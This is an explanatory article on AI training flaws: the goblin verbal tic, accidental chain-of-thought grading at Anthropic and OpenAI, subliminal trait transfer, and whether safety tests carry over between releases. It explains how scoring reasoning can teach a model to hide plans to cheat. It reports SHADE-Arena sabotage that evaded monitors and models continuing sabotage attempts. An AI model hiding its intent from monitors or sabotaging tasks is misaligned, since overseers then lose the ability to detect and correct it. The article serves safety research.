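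OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But during training, mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. This is compatible with the ratio of 78 to 1. If mentions rose from 1 to 2 per 100 Nerdy answers, and from 1 to 2 per 7,800 other answers, both rates would double without changing the ratio. The same weights produce the answers under every personality, so training on one personality can easily change the others.

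OpenAI also describes a five-step feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. The tic then appears more often in the model's attempts at RL tasks. OpenAI uses some of these attempts as SFT examples, and a model trained on them produces the tic even more readily. In these last two steps, the habit no longer depends on the original reward.

### Why the habit survived into GPT-5.5

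GPT-5.5 is the most informative release in this case because it probably had a new base model and so inherited no weights from GPT-5.4. OpenAI also never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5. Yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses are excluded.

The most direct explanation for GPT-5.5's use of "goblin" and "gremlin" is that OpenAI found both words in the model's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The faulty reward may also have contributed, since GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause. OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison that would separate the two effects, such as training one copy of the model on cleaned examples with the old reward and another on the old examples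 with a corrected reward.

Shared weights are an unlikely explanation even if GPT-5.5 reused an old base, because a network pretrained before the Nerdy reward existed could hardly have learned the goblin habit from that reward. The weights could have carried the habit only if OpenAI had built GPT-5.5 on an already post-trained model or had updated the old base with text from recent models. A new base could also have learned some of the habit in pretraining. GPT-5.5's stated cutoff is later than the release of GPT-5.1, so its training text may include GPT-5.1 answers that users posted online, along with their jokes about them. In that case, cleaning the SFT data wouldn't remove the whole habit.

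OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If its former users then saw goblins mentioned as often as everyone else did, the retirement alone would have cut mentions by about two-thirds, and OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 Thinking do show a drop. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the standing prompt in Codex. The instruction suppresses the habit but leaves it in the weights. OpenAI also published a command for users who want to run Codex without the instruction.

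### What happens when a reward depends on the reasoning

Recent models write a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer. Developers can read it, or have another model read it, to look for signs of misbehaviour. How well this works is called monitorability. To protect monitorability, developers try to score only the model's actions and answer, not the CoT.

Scoring a model's reasoning can teach it to hide plans to cheat. Suppose a model gets one point on a programming task if it cheats and none if it tries honestly and fails. A grader that can see the chain of thought deducts half a point whenever it finds a plan to cheat. Cheating then scores 0.5 if the model writes down its plan and 1 if it doesn't, so training favours silent cheating over both open cheating and honest failure. A larger penalty would discourage open cheating further, but silent cheating would still score highest. In *The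 Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's warning that directly optimising the chain of thought "can cause a model to hide its intent".

Such training may change what a model writes down more than what it can work out without writing, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned. If Redwood is right, a monitor could still catch a complicated plan, because the model would need to work through it in writing, but the model could more easily leave out a simple motive.

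### Anthropic's three incidents

Redwood counts three incidents at Anthropic. In the first, the process that scored Claude Opus 4 could take the model's chain of thought into account, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to prevent this. The policy was clearer by December 2025, when Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, to clarify that it was still refraining from training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

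Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the second incident. A technical error let the reward depend on the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (single attempts at RL tasks). These episodes were concentrated late in training, and in all of them simulated users asked for long reports on topics related to misuse. Few episodes were affected, but an overseer would particularly want to see a model's full reasoning on such topics.

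Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a much larger error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of RL episodes, the code that calculated the reward had access to the chain of thought. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the February figure of less than 0.01% covered only one of two errors in Opus 4.6. Anthropic gives the 8% figure for Mythos Preview alone, although Redwood has applied it to all three models. The error also affected 7.8% of episodes in the training of a later release, Claude Opus 4.7.

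The 8% is an upper limit on the share of episodes in which this error directly rewarded or penalised reasoning, because the reasoning didn't necessarily change the score when the code had access to it. A program that compares a finished spreadsheet with the correct one gives the same result whatever the chain of thought contains. But in some cases the code included preference models, which are trained to score text roughly as people would, and the reasoning could well have affected their scores.

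Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The most suggestive evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26%. With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts, significantly more often than earlier models had. With reasoning switched off, it did so in 16%, compared with 26% for Opus 4.5. So Opus 4.6 was better at sabotage only when it wrote out its reasoning and the monitor could read it.

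Mythos Preview went slightly further in the same direction, succeeding undetected in about 3.8% of attempts with long chains of thought, up from about zero for earlier models. Damage from the grading error could explain the increase, but so could greater capability. Anthropic had also suggested another cause for the change in Opus 4.6 before it disclosed the larger error. Both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had learned early in training from reasoning text written by older models, and they sometimes wrote similar text in their answers, where the reward could legitimately affect it.

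Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 was hiding information in the wording of its reasoning, for example by using numbered lists to mean one thing and bullet points another. Researchers trained two copies of the Opus 4.6 base on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, one with the original reasoning and the other with a paraphrase that would destroy any such code. The two models scored about the same on a mathematics competition, so a hidden code is unlikely. But the test can't detect information the model leaves out, and a model has little reason to leave out anything incriminating when it solves a mathematics problem.

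### OpenAI's incident and its evidence

Redwood's article about Anthropic praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chain of thought out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system that automatically detects when training scores the chain of thought, ran it on earlier training runs, and found that it had made a similar mistake.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses an OpenAI report that Redwood had seen in draft. During some of the RL for recent OpenAI models, the graders, which were language models that helped set the reward, read transcripts that accidentally included the chain of thought. The affected graders scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The error also affected GPT-5.4 Instant, which answers more quickly.

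OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done much harm. Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that couldn't, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the monitorability score, but it didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In several other experiments, it deliberately graded the chain of thought. All but one of these experiments graded more samples this way than the training of any affected release had, and the properties that OpenAI examined did not change substantially.

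OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives more detail on monitorability. In 13 evaluations, a second model reads the chain of thought and judges whether the first model did something an overseer should know about. The score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor flags and TNR is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. On average, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly better than GPT-5.2 Thinking and somewhat worse than GPT-5 Thinking. These comparisons can't isolate the grading error, since the models differ in many other ways.

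GPT-5.4 Thinking did substantially worse than GPT-5 Thinking on two tests, one of how models use remembered information and one of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its overseers. After reading examples by hand, OpenAI attributed much of the drop to the monitor and the grading model applying different standards. It plans to leave both tests out of future system cards until it has fixed them. The explanation is plausible, and the scheming result is based on few positive cases. But a loss of candid reasoning would matter most for scheming, so the next few releases will lack the most relevant comparison unless OpenAI fixes that test soon.

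The system card also reports a test of controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. When the chain of thought was 10,000 characters long, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.2%. These low rates are reassuring about deliberate concealment. They are less informative about accidental grading of the chain of thought, which could make a model stop mentioning a topic without making it any better at following instructions about its reasoning.

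### What OpenAI's tests could have missed

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the error would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect.

In Redwood's hypothetical scenario, the model refers to a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down those attempts and no others. They would make up

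0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 0.0015% of all attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.) Over a long RL run, the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The rest of its reasoning wouldn't change, so its monitorability score wouldn't either. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood tentatively put the chance that the error had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying material at 3%.

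The comparison between graders can't exclude an effect of this size. Two graders that both lack access to the reasoning, but have slightly different prompts, might disagree 3% of the time. An extra 1% of disagreement caused by the chain of thought would be lost in that noise. If the whole training run contained ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, the affected part would be

0.01 × 0.015 × 10¹³ = 1.5 billion tokens

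Most published research on how quickly RL damages monitorability uses less training than that. In the simplified model of RL used above for the goblins, a preference one hundredth as strong takes a hundred times as many updates to have the same effect. Commercial RL runs may include that many updates.

OpenAI's experiments reduce this worry for the properties they covered, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Training could affect rare mentions of a bad motive quite differently, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test them directly.

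If the error did suppress such mentions, a monitor might still catch a harmful action that the model had to plan in writing. The developer would mainly lose evidence about the model's motives. The developer might then trust the model too much and train the next model on its output.

The evidence is also more convincing to readers who trust OpenAI. Redwood considers the argument very reasonable if one assumes the missing details favour the company. It would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of presenting evidence selectively.

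### How later models could inherit the damage

Developers often start a new model's post-training by having it imitate reasoning written by earlier models, so that it reasons fairly well when RL begins. Opus 4.6 learned mostly from the reasoning of Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview learned from the reasoning of earlier Claude models, which had learned from older ones. Anthropic traces this chain back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A model could therefore learn to leave such content out even if it was built on a new base and no grader had ever seen its own chain of thought.

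Filtering the data can add to the problem. Anthropic reports that it filtered some of its SFT data, drawn from previous models' transcripts, with tools that had access to the chain of thought. As an invented example, suppose that ten of 100 transcripts involve cheating, and that the model admits to it in its reasoning in five of those ten. If the filter removes those five, the next model learns from 95 transcripts, five of which contain cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention. Cheating falls from 10% to about 5% of the data, but the share of it detectable from the reasoning falls from half to zero. The real filters may have targeted something quite different.

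In its article on Anthropic, Redwood Research warns that later models "could partially inherit obfuscated thinking" if developers start their training on the affected models' reasoning. In its review of OpenAI's report, Redwood argues that such inheritance might matter more than the 1.5% of attempts that the graders scored by mistake. Spillover, in which rewarding tidy answers makes the reasoning tidier too, could also matter more. A commenter on the review added that imitating even candid reasoning could do harm by teaching the new model that reasoning should look presentable, but suspected that the effect would be small if the imitation came before RL.

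OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers some support, finding that both RL and model-generated data can increase controllability. But OpenAI calls controllability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, and the finding doesn't show that any damage passed from an accidentally graded model to its successor. Inheritance is still a conjecture for the Claude and GPT models that these errors affected.

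### Why the goblins were easier to notice

People noticed the goblins within weeks because the habit appeared in public, in ordinary words that OpenAI could count. Finding the cause took until the spring. With the grading errors, the companies found a fault in their training systems first, then looked for its effects and found no clear ones.

If those errors did have an effect, it may have been that certain statements disappeared from the reasoning, and a disappearance is hard to spot. Suppose a model used to mention some worrying motive in 0.1% of its transcripts and then stopped. A tester would need to read about 3,000 transcripts from the new model to be reasonably sure that the mentions had gone, since even at the old rate there would be a 5% chance of finding none:

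0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The tester would also need transcripts from before the error and would have to know which motive to look for, whereas a few annoyed users were enough to reveal the goblin problem.

Anthropic monitored its training, but mainly for other faults. It checked tasks in advance for loopholes and for mismatches between instructions and rewards, and it used automated monitors to look for bad behaviour during RL. In one trial, a key component of these monitors detected about 90% of a set of realistic cheating strategies. But an attempt at a task can look normal whether or not the reward code has access to the reasoning, so the most direct way to find this kind of error is to inspect what the code receives.

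Redwood Research suggests that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger of Anthropic's two technical errors. A simple calculation supports this. If a fraction f of episodes is affected, the chance that n random episodes include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Error | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
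| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Anthropic, smaller error in Opus 4.6 | At most 0.01% | At most 1% | At least 30,000 |

These figures depend on the inspector knowing to look for exposed reasoning in the samples. For rare errors, Redwood proposes an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought in a transcript and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a few hours of work could have revealed the larger error while it was affecting Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a couple of weeks would have been enough to set up a reasonably reliable check. Redwood admits that it is guessing about how Anthropic works, but even a much more expensive check would have cost little compared with training Mythos Preview.

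Fixing the consequences of a reward error may be harder than finding it. OpenAI could remove many mentions of goblins from its data by searching for the word, but a developer can't search for a sentence that an earlier model left out of its reasoning. Discarding all the reasoning text from affected models would lose a lot of useful training data.

Another option is to train the new model to reason more openly. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information, which for reasoning C and output Y is

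I(C; Y) = Σ p(c, y) log₂ [p(c, y) / (p(c) p(y))]

If a model refuses half of a set of requests and its reasoning always shows whether it will refuse, the reasoning carries one bit of information about that choice. If the reasoning reads the same either way, it carries none. The method uses no monitor that the model could learn to fool. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, one of them by training it against a monitor, and all three improved.

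The method may not restore everything that accidental grading could remove. It rewards reasoning that helps predict the output. A misaligned goal that has not yet affected the model's behavior would not help predict the output, so the training would not reward the model for mentioning it again.

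## How traits pass through text written by earlier versions

The goblins were visible in OpenAI's training data, but a model can also pass on a trait through text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. If a developer trains each release on text from the previous one, a trait could pass from one to the next without any reader or keyword search finding it in the data.

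### How number lists can carry a preference

The usual experiment starts with two copies of one model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the first copy, the teacher, gets a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter keeps only the replies made up entirely of numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune the second copy, the student, on 10,000 of these replies, without the system prompt, and ask it for its favourite animal.

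*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. The student named cats 3.1% of the time before training and 91.1% afterwards. A control student trained on an unbiased teacher's lists named cats 2.9% of the time, so training on numbers doesn't by itself make a model name cats more often. The effect was weaker when the biased teacher answered medical questions instead, with the student naming cats 34.3% of the time. Most post-training data is closer to medical answers than to random numbers, so 91% is probably near the top of the range.

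Misalignment can pass between models in the same way. A student model whose training data contained no references to violence gave the answer that Hughes (2026) used as an article title, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences for animals and faces can also pass through numbers in models that process images, though the strength of the effect varies with the preference and the model.

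This kind of transfer also occurs in models that aren't language models. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated a demonstration by Cloud and colleagues with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The researchers trained a teacher to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. They then trained a student on 60,000 images of random noise to match only the teacher's three extra outputs. The student never saw a digit during training, yet it classified 55% of test digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing. In a similar test by Li and colleagues, students scored 75% if they had the same starting weights as the teacher and 9.5% if they didn't.

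### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved that when a student shares its teacher's starting weights, one small training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument in symbols. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after it has learned the trait. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output on the training inputs changes when each weight changes slightly. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

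δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with the teacher's own change is

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

because a squared length can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for these inputs.

A toy network with two weights shows why a student trained on the teacher's number lists also acquires the teacher's trait. Suppose the trait depends only on the first weight, while the number lists depend on the sum of the two. Learning the trait raised the teacher's weights by 0.2 and 0.1, so the student, which starts from the teacher's original weights, has a sum that is 0.3 too low. A gradient step to correct the sum raises both of the student's weights by 0.3η, where η is the learning rate. Because the first weight rises, the student acquires some of the trait.

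The argument assumes that the teacher has changed only a little and that the student takes one small step of plain gradient descent. Two separately pretrained networks are too far apart for the approximation to hold. The argument also doesn't strictly cover the cat experiment, because the teacher there has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt.

The theorem also doesn't cover long training. The first step changes the student's weights, which changes J. Many combinations of weights give similar outputs, so the student can come to match the teacher's outputs while moving in directions unrelated to the trait. Zhang and Chen found that as the teacher's weights moved further from the start, students at first learned more and then learned less.

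Experiments suggest that the effect often survives long training anyway. Kitkana and Arora measured whether each step that made the student imitate the teacher's extra outputs also moved it towards better digit recognition. It did in 78% of steps, though the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed this small component from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the teacher's extra outputs just as well. A penalty for moving away from the original outputs, strong at first and then gradually relaxed, only cut accuracy from 55% to 49%.

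### Whether the student needs the same base

Cloud and colleagues found that preferences generally did not pass through number lists between models with different bases. Preferences did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which probably share a base.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They found that the cat prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity:

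v = average activity with the cat prompt − average activity with a neutral prompt

The vector that makes the teacher model talk about cats also slightly changes which numbers it picks. The student learns a similar vector because that helps it predict the numbers, and so it also picks up the liking for cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Preferences generally didn't transfer for animals whose vectors couldn't change the original model's preferences, such as raccoons and frogs. A separately pretrained model represents cats differently, so training on the same numbers won't necessarily lead it to its own cat vector.

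Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between cats and particular numbers is based on meaning, as in the saying that cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that the signal depends largely on arbitrary details of the particular network.

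A shared base still isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models that had different parts of their history in common. They counted the students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student, and measured how much those students had gained over their own controls:

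| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same base (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits usually transferred only weakly between different bases. Sharing the same random starting weights accounted for only part of the effect, so sharing the finished base matters most. There were outliers, including a 61-point gain in a pair that shared neither starting weights nor data order. The strongest of these results often came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability.

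Sharing a base matters much less in another training method, on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In their small models, sharing a base gave no consistent advantage. The final stage of DeepSeek-V4's post-training is broadly similar to this method.

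Much of this signal is visible in the teacher's next-word probabilities. The text never mentions bears, but the teacher gives "bear" a higher probability, and the student learns from that. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, the researchers left 43 animal-name tokens out of the comparison, and transfer fell sharply but didn't stop.

Ordinary prose can also carry a bias from one model family to another, apparently through its meaning. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues transferred a bias between families with a simple dataset of concise answers, and none of their defences could reliably detect the bias in the data.

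### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues think that subliminal learning is mostly a side effect of LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights W₀ and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices. The rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its size. The researchers found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. In one case, a student trained under Qwen's standard system prompt named wolves 50% of the time with that prompt and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training.

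Tang and colleagues still saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model with 160 million weights, so developers can't rely on training all the weights to prevent it. Other replications also conflict. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe got preferences of almost 100% in the 8B version. Because the results are so sensitive to the settings, one failed attempt is weak evidence that a trait can't pass between two particular releases.

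The amount of data is less of an obstacle. Demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), and DeepSeek used far more than that to fine-tune R1. However, each of these experiments used a teacher with one strong trait that researchers had chosen, and that teacher produced every example. Accidental subliminal transfer between commercial releases is a conjecture.

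### Whether repetition makes traits grow

A trait that passes from one release to the next might get stronger each time. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, using seven traits that included sycophancy, misalignment, superstitious optimism and a mystical manner they called "bliss". ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They gave a model one trait by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples. The model then wrote new examples, which the researchers used to train a fresh copy of the original model. That copy wrote the next set, and so on. Only the text passed from one round to the next, as when a developer starts each release from the base model but trains it on the previous release's output. Unlike the number lists, the text could express the trait openly.

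GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's score.

With SFT on Qwen3-4B, most traits held steady or faded. Given enough data, bliss lasted at least 20 rounds without growing. Superstitious optimism grew in a run that started from 24 examples, but it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round in a run that started from 26. When the researchers repeated the 24-example run ten times with different random seeds, the trait never grew. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats, but in none when they also retrained the first model.

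The researchers also had base models write free-form documents, to imitate the AI-written web pages that enter pretraining data. They used two Qwen 3 models and two small Llama models. Traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs, or about 4%.

When a trait grew stronger, it usually ruined the model. One very optimistic model ended up replying almost entirely with good-luck emojis, and a developer would be unlikely to release a model like that.

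Preference training was the exception. In each round, the researchers started from the previous round's weights and used DPO to train the model to prefer its latest answers to the original model's. This imitates a developer that builds each release on the last while users keep favouring the newest style. Optimism and bliss grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to the top of the scale. The answers often stayed coherent, though in one example the sentences became very short. The growth mostly disappeared when the researchers restarted from the original model in each round, and it didn't occur when they kept the accumulated weights but used SFT instead of DPO. Growth therefore seems to need both accumulated weight changes and a steady push in one direction.

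These experiments used small datasets, only 12 test questions per trait, and much simpler training than a commercial release gets. They are evidence that imitation alone doesn't usually make a trait grow stronger with each generation, but weaker evidence of how fast a trait would fade in a commercial series.

### Retention and new pressure

A simple recurrence separates what a release inherits from what its own training adds. Let xₖ be the strength of a trait in release k. Let r be the share that the next release retains, and s the amount that a faulty reward adds each time:

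xₖ₊₁ = r xₖ + s

If r is below 1, the trait settles where the loss and the addition balance. Setting x = rx + s gives

x = s/(1 − r)

Suppose the reward adds 2 points to a trait with each release. If each release retains 80% of the trait's previous level, the trait settles at 2/0.2, or 10 points. At 95% retention, it settles at 40. A reward error too small to notice in one release can therefore produce a strong habit if retention is high.

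If the developer then fixes the reward, s becomes zero, but the trait fades gradually. At 80% retention, it falls from 10 points to 8 after one release and 6.4 after two, and takes about three releases to halve. In the goblin case, s came from the faulty reward and much of r came from the reused examples, so OpenAI had reason to fix both.

If r is 1, the trait grows by s with every release. If r is above 1, the trait grows even without a faulty reward. For example, when r is 1.1, a trait that starts at 10 points reaches about 26 after ten releases if s is 0, and about 58 if s is 2.

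The SFT and document experiments mostly seem to have an r at or slightly below 1 and an s of 0. Repeated DPO adds pressure in every round, so it seems to have a positive s, although r could also be above 1. The equation is only a rough guide, because a score out of 100 can't grow forever and r isn't constant if two extra examples can turn growth into decay.

### What filtering can and cannot stop

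Content filtering reduces the part of r that comes from visible examples. Call that part v and the hidden part h, so that r = v + h. A filter that catches a fraction f of the visible examples leaves

r = (1 − f)v + h

Suppose v is 0.7, h is 0.1 and the reward adds 2 points per release. Without a filter, the trait settles at 10 points. A filter that catches 90% of visible examples lowers that to about 2.4, and a perfect filter lowers it to about 2.2. Improving the filter beyond 90% therefore hardly helps, and the developer needs to fix the reward to reduce the trait much further.

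Even a filter that removes every visible sign of a trait fails if a large share of the trait passes through data that seems unrelated to it. In Li and colleagues' cat experiment, the teacher model named cats about 90% of the time and the student 91%, so nearly all of the trait passed through data that contained only numbers. The share could be far smaller for real post-training data, but nobody has published an estimate for commercial models.

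Filtering should therefore work well against a verbal tic or openly bad advice, but it can't be relied on to stop a trait that has left only statistical traces, especially if the old and new versions share a base. Branching from the base doesn't prevent this transfer, because the new model starts from the same weights as the one that wrote the text and can pick up the trait again. Using text from a model with a different base should block most of what passes through number lists, but not a bias carried by the meaning of prose. On-policy distillation requires a different kind of filter, since the trait can be in the teacher's probabilities without appearing in the text.

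Rewriting the text may help keep traits from passing through it. Hadley and Gultepe note that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. But Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning in paraphrasing datasets, so a rewriting model that has the trait could presumably reintroduce it.

Developers can also use the model to inspect the data. Hadley and Gultepe calculated how training on the lists would change the original model, and found that the average change pointed partly towards the teacher's bias. Their teachers were biased with a steering vector, which is an easier case than a trait that arose by accident. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes another way to recover a teacher's trait from its data, by searching for a prompt that would explain the data.

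The most direct check is to train a spare copy of the base on the new data and test the result. The tests need to be broad, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than it picks up the teacher's own trait. The check also needs to use the whole training mixture, because the hidden German habit in Clarke and colleagues' experiment appeared only when the researchers added clean data.

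## Whether a safety test of one version says anything about the next

Safety tests of a large model take time and money, so a developer that releases a new version every few months has a reason to rely on earlier results. The argument is that version k+1 is probably safe because it has the same base as version k, which passed its safety tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a cautious form of this argument. It gives four reasons for thinking the company's models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed: experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of the training the models actually received, and tests of the models themselves. Precedent is therefore only part of the support for the conclusion. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that abilities and tendencies might change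 suddenly with scale and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Strictly speaking, a test describes only the weights that the tester had. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that its results hold until the developer's next update, when testing has to start again. Anyone who wants to reach past the update needs to know three other quantities:

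real failure rate of version k+1 = test score of version k + sampling error + gap between test and real use + change from k to k+1

A shared base mainly limits the last of these, and it may not limit it by much.

### How far one round of training can move a score

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the change in two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each on 14,624 ordinary instructions and answers from either Alpaca or a similar dataset, Dolly, with all safety-related questions left out. They repeated every run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, which gave 150 checkpoints including some control runs. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench test and used a grading model to count how many the checkpoint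 fulfilled.

All the models trained on these datasets fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than the models they started from. The seed also mattered. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes and differing only in seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. With 440 requests, each score has a standard error of about two points, so five equally harmful models would typically span about 4.6 points. Chance variation in the answers probably doesn't explain the full nine-point spread, but this was the widest of many spreads, and the widest would be larger than typical even by chance.

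When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, the score changed much less. New content or a new format therefore seems to cause most of the damage, rather than fine-tuning itself. A release trained mostly on its predecessor's output might score closer to its predecessor on safety tests than one trained on new material.

These were small models, trained with a method that needs little compute and without the safety examples that a commercial developer would normally include. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, its score improved, and they suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures to the process. It is also unclear which models the researchers started from, because the paper calls Llama and Mistral instruction-tuned, but its links use the names of Meta's and Mistral's base models. If they used the base models, part of the increase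 could come from those models learning to follow instructions, including unsafe ones.

*SafeTune* (2026) measures the average refusal rate on seven tests before and after fine-tuning four open models that had definitely been through post-training. It covers 16 combinations of these models and up to five subjects, including mathematics, code, medicine and law. Fine-tuning changed the refusal rate by as much as 64.5 percentage points. Training on code had a negligible effect on one model and larger effects on others, so the type of training isn't enough to predict the change. *SafeTune* recommends testing every checkpoint that a developer deploys.

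Safety test results also vary unevenly across commercial releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude models would continue a sabotage attempt that was already under way. Claude Opus 4.6 actively continued in 3% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Mythos Preview in 7%, while Opus 4.7 never did. A tester who saw only the Opus 4.7 result would have been too optimistic about Mythos Preview. Which of these models share a base isn't public. AISI also advises caution because its tests cover few kinds of misbehaviour.

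### When the next version can do more

A model can pass a safety test because it is unwilling to do something harmful or because it is unable to. A pass that results from inability is no longer valid once the developer improves the model, even if the model's values stay the same.

Small gains in reliability can have a large effect on long tasks. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and the model succeeds at each with probability p. The chance of completing the whole attack is

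p¹⁰

A model that completes each step of a ten-step task 80% of the time succeeds at the whole task 11% of the time. If more RL on the same base raises the per-step rate to 95%, it succeeds 60% of the time. The tester would have had no warning of this increase from the first result unless the test also recorded how far the model got.

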